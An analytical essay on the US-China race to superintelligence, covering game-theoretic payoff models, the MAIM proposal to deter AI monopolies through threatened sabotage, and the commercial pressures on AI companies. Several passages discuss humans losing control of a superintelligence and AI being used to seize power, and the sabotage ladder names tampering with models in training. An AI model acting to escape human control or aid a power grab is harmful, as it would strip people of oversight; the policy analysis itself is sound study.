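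This is the strongest of the three arguments, because it relies on the race view's own account of how a country would win. Supporters of racing can reply that the leading country could still slow down at the critical moment, but this works only if its lead is large and its rival neither steals the models nor attacks.

The third danger is concentrated power, which Aschenbrenner also acknowledges. Katzke and Futerman add that a race makes a dictatorship at home harder to prevent. People would want a superintelligence to refuse illegal orders, as a good soldier would, and someone would have to decide which principles come before its operators' instructions. Such decisions need public debate, but a project racing to build superintelligence would work quickly and in secret.

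### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Many people who agree that a race would be bad for everyone still think it is unavoidable because they see it as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines this as a situation in which both players would prefer to cooperate, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. A government in this situation would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped.

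Katzke and Futerman argue that the choice is really a trust dilemma, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does and defects only out of fear that the other will defect. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so under these payoffs states need very little trust to hold back.

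The result depends on the payoffs, and Katzke and Futerman give another example in which racing is rational. A government believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will, and it considers any Chinese superintelligence equally disastrous. So it builds, because 10% is the smaller risk. If an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%, the government would choose not to build.

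Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a trust dilemma more gradually. They start with the payoffs they think a supporter of racing has in mind and change one payoff after each argument. The last column of this table follows from the payoffs, and the last row adds Katzke and Futerman's example for comparison.

| Payoffs to one state | Both hold back | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone | Trust needed before holding back is better |
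|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never better |
| A race is more dangerous than it looks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never better |
| Winning may not bring a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never better; equal if the state is certain |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Above 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Above 11% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the percentages are just illustrations and only the order of the payoffs matters. That order is enough to show which of their arguments changes the result. Making a race more dangerous does not change it, because a state that fears its rival will race still does better by racing. Doubting the prize isn't quite enough either, since in the third row a state with any doubt about its rival should still race. Only the last step, in which cooperation itself makes AI safer, gives a state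 that is uncertain about its rival a reason to hold back. The case against racing therefore depends heavily on whether states can cooperate, and so on treaties and ways of checking compliance.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that a state's decision whether to race affects its rival's. A government that announces a race leads the other side to expect one, which lowers trust on both sides. They therefore don't accept that a state should treat its rival's decision to race as fixed. They leave open what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless.

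### How bad would catastrophe have to be?

The two games can be versions of the same one, with different costs. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a normal programme and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. The first to build AGI gets a larger payoff than the second, which still benefits from the technology.

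They find that when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying, both countries tend to hurry, even though both would be better off if they changed course together. If the perceived risk is larger, the countries may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose building AGI first is worth 10 to a country and coming second is worth 4. If both countries hurry or neither does, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 7. A country that hurries alone is certain to win, but if either country builds AGI in a hurry, both lose K.

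If its rival hurries, a country gets 7 − K by hurrying and 4 − K by keeping to the normal programme, so hurrying is better whatever the value of K. If its rival does not hurry, the country gets 10 − K by hurrying and 7 by not hurrying, so hurrying is better only when K is below 3. With K = 2, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both hurry and each gets 5, although each would get 7 if neither hurried. With K = 5, each country would prefer the normal programme as long as it trusted the other to choose it too.

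Much of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about the size of K compared with the prize. RAND's model assumes that exactly one of the countries will build AGI and that neither can choose to stop altogether, so it can't show whether a joint halt would last. Abraham and colleagues also give both countries the same beliefs about the risks, though real governments' beliefs may differ. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Root adds risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

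*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which losing can be as bad as a disaster, by letting disaster be much worse than losing. States can either race, with a 15% risk of disaster, or pause, with none. The 15% is based on surveys of researchers, whose answers vary widely.

A rough calculation, simpler than their full model, shows what that figure implies. Suppose two equal countries compete for a prize worth 1 that goes entirely to the winner. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A country that raced alone and was sure to win unless there was a catastrophe would have an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is the harm from a catastrophe. That is less than 0.5 only if C is above about 2.3, so a government that expected to race alone would hold back only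 if it thought a catastrophe was more than twice as bad as winning was good.

In the full model, two evenly matched countries will both race if they do not fear catastrophe enough. If they fear it more, they face a trust dilemma, and if the expected harm is great enough, both pause whatever the other does. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage or when it is uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence.

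In another case, the leader pauses and the trailing country races, because the pause gives it its best chance to overtake. This complicates Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for a pause, because the leader has to expect its rival to race during it.

The key factor in this model is how severe governments believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think the belief that it would be severe is spreading, and cite open letters from scientists and polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But scientists and voters do not directly decide whether to race, and Trump, who does, dismisses the dangers.

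### Does safety cost speed?

All these models, and some of the experiments, assume that careful developers are slower. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simple AI race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also reacted to their opponents' earlier choices.

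*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of such a game, designed by Domingos and Han. The unsafe option earns 2.4 points in a round against a safe opponent and 2.0 against an unsafe one, while the safe option earns 1.0 and 0.6. But each unsafe choice adds to a risk that the player faces later. Experiments like these show how people respond to a trade-off between safety and speed that the designers built in. They don't show whether real companies have relaxed their precautions under pressure.

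In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) disputes the trade-off. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that companies report working more smoothly when rules are well designed, and that investment flows towards regulated markets. Much of the supporting research comes from environmental policy. One review in that field found that regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology.

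That is decent evidence that moderate rules, such as requirements to test and report, need not cost much. It is less relevant to the months-long pause that Aschenbrenner and many of his critics have in mind for the most dangerous stage. A carmaker can sell cars while it works on cleaner engines, but a developer that stops training its next model makes no progress towards finishing it.

Abiri's point is also a problem for opponents of racing. If safety took no extra time or resources, a race would give nobody a reason to neglect it, and one of their main objections would disappear. Both sides' arguments depend on safety being a significant burden, but they disagree about who will bear it.

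Some supporters of racing argue that speed helps safety, because researchers need advanced systems to study and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next replaces it. AI assistants might make up for the lost time, but a developer in a close race would be tempted to use them to build the next model instead.

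They also doubt that technical work would be enough. Much safety research consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use if competition prevents the developer from stopping when the result is bad. Even AI that did what its users wanted could help one group seize power or frighten a rival into a preventive attack. A long series of disruptions might wear down society's ability to cope, or people might hand over decisions to AI one by one until they could no longer take them back. Preventing such harms takes laws and agreements, and faster AI research doesn't make legislatures work faster.

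### Is there a single finish line?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that there is no such thing as a GDP race, because no level of national income counts as winning. AGI may be similar. They imagine numbered levels of capability, where the race view assumes that a country reaching some level dominates every country below it. The advantage may instead depend on the size of the gap, so that a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Reaching a particular level first would then do little to determine which country dominates.

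The leader in AI may find it hard to open a large gap over its rivals. Extra computing power brings diminishing returns, which makes it easier to catch up with the leader than to move ahead. A rival can also train its systems on the leader's outputs or steal the models outright. Abiri reports that the difference in performance between leading American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures date from 2025, and systems with similar test scores can still differ more widely in how useful they are.

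The main reason to expect a large gap is that AI could begin to improve itself quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might happen but argue that people would then be more likely to lose control of it, in which case no country would hold the advantage.

Doubts that AGI would bring a sudden, decisive advantage also weaken some of the arguments against racing. If the advantage comes gradually, a trailing state has less reason to attack, which reduces the first danger Katzke and Futerman describe. Their argument is still consistent, because it applies only to people who believe in a decisive advantage. Those who don't can support ordinary competition in AI, as in any other industry, without supporting a race to AGI.

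Competition can be dangerous even when it has no end point. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to hurry into three parts: competition with rivals, the fact that a developer would not bear all the harm from a disaster, and its preference for having the benefits sooner. A developer with no competitors would therefore still have some reason to go too fast. The paper also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high.

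### Does safety research help rivals too?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team's precautions protect only its own AI. In practice, a method for making AI systems safe could be published and used by anyone. Rendall and colleagues argue that every state should want this, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think a state that solved the alignment problem would have the same reason to share its solution, and that other states would probably adopt it.

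If they are right, a country can reduce the danger without waiting for a treaty or giving up its lead. This option is attractive to both sides of the argument, since even a government determined to win could fund the research and publish it. However, publishing a method would not protect anyone from developers who won't take the time to use it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

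Teams are also less willing to share when their enmity, e, is higher. In the model, a rival's safe success is worth 1 − e, so a team whose help turns a rival's disaster into a success gains 0.6 if e = 0.4 and nothing if e = 1. A government convinced that a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as extinction would therefore see no point in making it safer. Sharing is also harder when methods for controlling AI make it more useful, because the rival then gets a better product as well as a safer one. A country that expects its rival to publish such methods has less reason to fund its own research.

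## The case for deterring an AGI monopoly by threat of sabotage

Katzke and Futerman treat the danger of an attack by a frightened rival as a reason not to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the same danger as a deterrent. They argue that governments will sabotage any rival that comes close to sole control of superintelligence, and that a government which expects this has little reason to seek such control. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, now leads AI at Meta. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the standoff in which each side could still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

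In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney separates MAIM into a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast is that Chinese sabotage, or the threat of it, will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that governments should make the threat more dependable, because a slow advance by both countries under mutual threat is the safest path likely to be available. Someone could accept the forecast and still think it would be better if the United States could build superintelligence alone.

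### Why a rival would sabotage the project

A government that sees a rival building superintelligence has reason to fear both that the rival will dominate it and that the rival will lose control of the system, which would threaten even the rival's allies. Stopping the project removes both dangers, so the government does not have to decide which is more likely.

The danger would grow fastest during what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call an intelligence recursion, when AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and even a short lead might become decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that promises of good behaviour wouldn't help much, because Russia, for example, would not rely on an American assurance to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

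Hendrycks and Khoja also think sabotage would be fairly easy at present. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Guarding against sabotage would take time and money that the developer needs for the race.

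A government would have a ladder of responses:

1. It could spy on the project.
2. It could sabotage the project covertly, for example by tampering with a model during training.
3. It could launch open cyberattacks on the data centres.
4. It could strike the data centres with missiles.
5. It could threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down. Delaney's version of the ladder also includes hiring criminals to cut cables, assassinating leading researchers and, at the top, exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to wreck its electronics. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

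Two other policies accompany MAIM. The first, nonproliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors by controlling advanced chips and protecting models from theft. The threat of sabotage would not deter a terrorist group using a stolen model, because the group has no large data centre to lose. Under the second, competitiveness, states would use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and would secure their own supply of chips. Governments could therefore keep developing AI under MAIM as long as they did not seek a monopoly, though a rival may find it hard to tell a strong competitor from a state that wants one.

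### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name suggests a closer resemblance to MAD than the two arrangements have.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat is against | A whole society | The AI project first, then wider targets |
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack, which is a distinct event | Progress in AI research, which is usually gradual |
| Who can see the trigger | The target, through satellites and radar | Outsiders only in part, through spies or inspections |
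| Time to respond | Minutes | Months or more on Hendrycks and Khoja's view, but possibly days or weeks |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What survives | Enough warheads to retaliate | Staff, methods and perhaps copies of the model, so work may resume |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make MAD stable, such as a clear trigger and near-certain retaliation. They conclude that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM should not be judged by these features, because it depends on acting first, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme, whereas MAD depends on retaliation. They argue that the victim does not need to know who sabotaged its project, because the risk of losing it is a deterrent either way. They add that MAIM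 only has to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement that lets them check on one another.

The reply deals with attribution but not with visibility, since a state can't stop a project in time if it doesn't know how far the work has got. The comparison with Iran also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that the United States and China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

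### When sabotage is worth the risk

A government thinking about sabotage has to compare the loss it would avoid with the retaliation it might provoke. Let p be the chance that the rival's project, left alone, ends in domination by the rival or in loss of control, and let L be how bad that would be. Sabotage removes a share q of this risk, but it has a chance r of starting a war, which would do harm W. Sabotage is worthwhile when

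p × q × L > r × W.

Suppose L is 100 and W is 200, so war would be twice as bad as the outcome the government fears. A cyberattack removes 20% of the risk and has a 2% chance of starting a war. A missile strike removes 60% of the risk and has a 15% chance of starting a war. If p is 30%, the cyberattack reduces the expected loss from the feared outcome by 6 and adds an expected loss of 4 from war. The strike reduces the expected loss from that outcome by 18 but adds 30 from war, so the government would choose the cyberattack.

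Now suppose the developer improves its computer security, so a cyberattack removes only 5% of the risk. The table shows the expected gain from each option after subtracting the expected harm from war.

| Chance that the project ends badly for the rival (p) | Cyberattack | Cyberattack after better security | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +2 | −2.5 | −12 |
| 60% | +8 | −1 | +6 |

When p is 30%, better security prevents any attack. When p is 60%, the government would have preferred a cyberattack, but better security makes a missile strike its best option. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of this second case, arguing that if AI projects could resist hackers and other sabotage, MAIM would depend only on the threat of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable.

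The numbers are invented, and a real government would not know any of them with confidence. It would act on its leaders' beliefs about p and r, which could change suddenly in a crisis.

### How often states attack to stop a rival's rise

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash 2025), a RAND working paper, studies when fear of AGI might lead a state to attack a rival to stop it from gaining a future advantage. Its framework has four factors: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to the terms of the inequality. The fourth reduces the third, because a government that expects a war anyway loses less by starting it now.

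They find that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, a conclusion they repeat in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. This fits poorly with MAIM, whose usual example is a trailing state sabotaging the leader. A leader that already had AGI might attack a rival that was about to catch up, and by then it would be too late to deter the monopoly.

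Past cases suggest that preventive attacks on nuclear powers are rare. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. In 1969, five years after China tested its first bomb, Soviet officials considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities, but the Soviet Union did not attack.

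But states have sometimes risked disastrous wars. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States was willing to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and might be again if a rival were about to gain a decisive advantage. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they were about to lose the race decisively.

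But Mueller also gives reasons why China might not attack. It might let the United States build AGI first, steal what it could and expect to put the technology to better use. In that case, an attack on American data centres would destroy the research that China hoped to copy. China might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build or finance them. This variety helps an attacker, who needs to find only one weak point, but the American AI industry is so large that it would be hard to cripple with a few small strikes. A larger attack would do more damage, but it would be harder to hide or deny and might bring a large response.

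*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the RAND researchers' finding that preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, since explaining how powerful AI may become could make war more likely. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. Delaney, by contrast, lists steps that supporters of MAIM might favour, including making China more worried about a race. MAIM needs leaders to be frightened enough for their threats to be credible, but the same fear makes them more likely to carry out those threats unnecessarily.

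### Where the red line would be

Deterrence usually depends on a red line, a limit the other side knows not to cross. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and others must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. The deterring state must be able and willing to carry out its threat. The expected cost of crossing the line must outweigh the gain, and the other government must respond to costs and benefits.

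Abecassis considers the red line the main weakness. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis replies that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that some people expect superintelligence to follow too quickly for a response. A state could also approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. A developer might even cross it without trying to, because a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, when even developers find it hard to predict what their next model will be able to do and can keep improving it after training.

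Events since then fit the second objection. In September 2026, Amodei cited the growing role of AI in Anthropic's own research. That role had grown gradually, with no obvious moment at which another government could have said that the company had gone too far.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. Early sabotage could also show a rival that it had gone too far.

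Vague threats can deter, but in the power grid example only the response is in doubt, because everyone would notice if the grid failed. In AI, the other side may not know that anything has happened. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat. He thinks the state would first have to threaten something easier to find, such as ordinary AI projects or targets outside AI, and its rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

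His alternative is to draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, both of which outsiders can see. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI made a similar proposal in 2023, calling for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. An early line is easier to enforce, but it would hold back advanced AI for everyone and delay some of its benefits, while MAIM would let ordinary development continue.

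### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. An attack on AI chips would have to work on different types of hardware run by different operators, who could switch off the power once they noticed the attack. In the strategy exercises Abecassis has seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it. He acknowledges that this is a small sample, and players in a game can't show how well a real cyberweapon would work.

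This limits how much the threat can deter. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. So a government that wants superintelligence may as well try. If the prize is as large as MAIM's supporters believe, even a modest chance of success could justify the attempt. A state could make the threat more frightening by adding attacks on targets unrelated to AI, but Abecassis thinks this would be much more likely to cause escalation.

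Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research. If other states threatened only its riskiest methods, it might choose safer ones. And if it ignored demands for talks and inspections, the other states would learn more about its intentions. These benefits are smaller than that of preventing a monopoly, but Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that few states would carry on if they expected such a strong response.

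Theft might work better than destruction, since a rival that steals the leader's models can keep up. A defender of MAIM suggested in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article that theft could count as maiming. But theft would not help against loss of control, because two countries would then have the dangerous system. Delaney adds that China might still fall behind with the same models, because it has less compute to run them.

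### Whether the threat makes a crisis safer

Rehman and colleagues worry that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early, and object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the coercive act is the bid for total dominance and that sabotage would be self-defence. They say bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would endanger peace in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think MAIM reduces the danger because governments would discuss their limits in advance and begin with milder steps.

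That is a good defence of the forecast, since a frightened state might attack even if nobody had ever proposed MAIM. It is a weaker defence of MAIM's recommendation that states keep their AI projects exposed to sabotage, because this advice creates risks of its own.

Wildeford and Delaney think a government might be too afraid of retaliation to carry out its threat of sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the country might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on American soil would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. American leaders might mistake a real warning for a bluff, or refuse a sensible compromise because it looked like giving in to blackmail.

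The two approaches conflict over where to build data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* favours remote sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Mueller notes that a state trying to deter attacks could instead put its facilities near civilians, which would make escalation look more likely. Both may be right about the effect of location, but they disagree about whether a government should make sabotage less dangerous or less tempting.

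Mueller's later work favours resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry better able to survive attacks, so that rivals would gain little from attacking. It draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres, if AGI turns out to depend on very large ones. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with restraint and assurances on both sides.

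Resilience is the better policy if rivals are only moderately afraid, as the first row of the earlier table suggests. Resilience becomes dangerous when a rival is convinced that it faces domination, because a well-protected project leaves that rival only the more violent options. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a heavily hardened, secret race would invite panic. Mazarr's version partly addresses this problem by pairing protection with restraint, but a country can't easily reassure a rival while racing hard to build superintelligence.

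Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The figures are one person's judgements, and the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. But the estimate is a useful correction to the claim that MAIM already describes how the great powers will behave.

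To judge whether MAIM would be desirable, Delaney compares a future that the United States and China share after a long slowdown with one that the United States dominates after racing ahead. If the slowdown raised the chance of solving alignment from 40% to 80%, for example, someone who thought the shared future more than half as good as the US-dominated one would prefer the slowdown, as long as the threats that produced it didn't lead to war.

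## The case that companies, more than states, drive the race

In the United States, companies build the leading models and decide when to train the next one, and their closest competitors are other American companies. Supporters of racing, their critics and the proponents of MAIM mostly ask what governments will do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blunt version of the case for focusing on companies, which holds that the race to AGI "is between predominantly US-headquartered companies" and that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction.

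If every Chinese developer stopped work tomorrow, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. If the American companies stopped instead, the US government would have no comparable project of its own to continue. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is mainly about how the US government could show restraint to its rivals, accepts that American companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI, and adds that the government might buy strategic capabilities from them. The Pentagon has already awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million, a tiny fraction of what these companies raise and spend.

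People who hold this view can accept that the two countries are rivals. They claim that commercial pressure would cause most of the haste even without the rivalry, and that companies cite the rivalry to avoid regulation. If they are right, a country could remove much of the pressure with its own laws, without waiting for a treaty.

### What investors are paying for

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 shows how much money is involved. The company and its co-founders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. A private sale at the same price raised another $26 billion. The public offering was the largest stock-market debut on record even before the underwriters bought their extra shares, and investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s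 record debut*. The seven co-founders each kept shares worth more than $18 billion.

Anthropic's IPO valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its revenue in October 2026 was equivalent to $81 billion a year, going by the figures in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), so investors paid about 18 times annual revenue. That makes sense only if they expect the company to keep growing very quickly. Customers can switch to a better model, so falling behind would put that growth at risk.

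The companies that own most of the data centres are spending even more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks their plans for capital spending, most of which now goes on AI infrastructure.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
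| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Between July and September, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. All four raised their spending plans during the year, which is consistent with each reacting to the others. But customer demand was also growing. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German investors' guide to the competition, reports that Google's cloud revenue had doubled in a year and Microsoft's Azure had grown by 48%.

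The same guide has figures that don't fit the idea that investors push companies to spend. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost 12.3% of its market value in a day after reporting its results, and Amazon's shares fell by about 7% because it had spent $42.4 billion more than it took in over twelve months. Alphabet still expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN (2026). Investor pressure is therefore a better explanation of spending at Anthropic, which needs outside money for its next models, than at Alphabet, whose managers are spending more than shareholders seem to like. Confidence in demand, or fear that a competitor will own the next big platform, better explains Alphabet's spending.

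### Spending committed years ahead

A company that has committed to buying computing power for years must earn enough to pay for it. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, citing the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic has committed more than $70 billion over the next 12 months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, or about $1.5 billion a month, and will now owe almost $6 billion a month. The commitments up to 2030 average roughly $100 billion a year, more than a year's revenue at the October rate.

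If Anthropic stopped training new models for six months, as Aschenbrenner expects developers may need to do, about $35 billion in payments would fall due in that time. It could use the idle chips to serve customers of its existing models, so much of the money would not be wasted. The greater danger would be that OpenAI or Google released something better, leaving Anthropic with the same bills and fewer customers. That danger would largely disappear if all the companies paused together. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, payment commitments like these would raise a team's enmity toward its rivals, and with it the risk of disaster.

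The larger companies have made similar promises. UDN reports that by the end of September, Alphabet had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not started. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

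Some of Anthropic's investors also profit directly when it trains more, because they sell chips or computing power. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in the private sale. Google, whose models compete with Anthropic's, also took part, as did Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD.

Companies can still turn down money. Altman said OpenAI had delayed its share sale to address safety concerns, though that does not delay the development of its models.

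### A few people and a few buildings

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, observes that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the most capable AI, and that most of the world's AI computing power is in a relatively small number of large data centres. Barnett lists the influence of AI companies among the factors that could lead governments to lose their ability to restrain AI, because that influence could deepen society's dependence on the technology and make states more likely to refuse international inspections.

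However, concentration also makes the companies easier to regulate, since a law that reached a handful of them would cover most of the work. Barnett classes company influence as reversible, whereas he thinks progress in algorithms is almost impossible to undo. (Whether governments actually control these companies is a separate question.)

### How companies use the China argument

*When the chips are down* (April 2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, describes technology actors as "power brokers" in the US-China race. Lu presents much of the paper's evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The evidence dates from 2017 to 2026 and includes executives' essays and testimony to Congress, advertisements, companies' submissions to government, defence contracts, political donations and the careers of officials.

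In 2017 the Chinese government set out a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to the New Yorker, Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI used the same argument to ask for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts.

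The brokers carry ideas and money between industry and government. Under President Biden, one group wanted to slow China down. Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, chaired a national commission that called in 2021 for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies. Several people behind the 2022 export controls had overlapped at CSET, a Washington research centre, and at the White House science office. Under Trump, officials with ties to Scale AI, the investor Peter Thiel and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited the race to argue for less regulation and for selling American technology around the world. The two groups therefore used the race to justify nearly opposite policies on chips.

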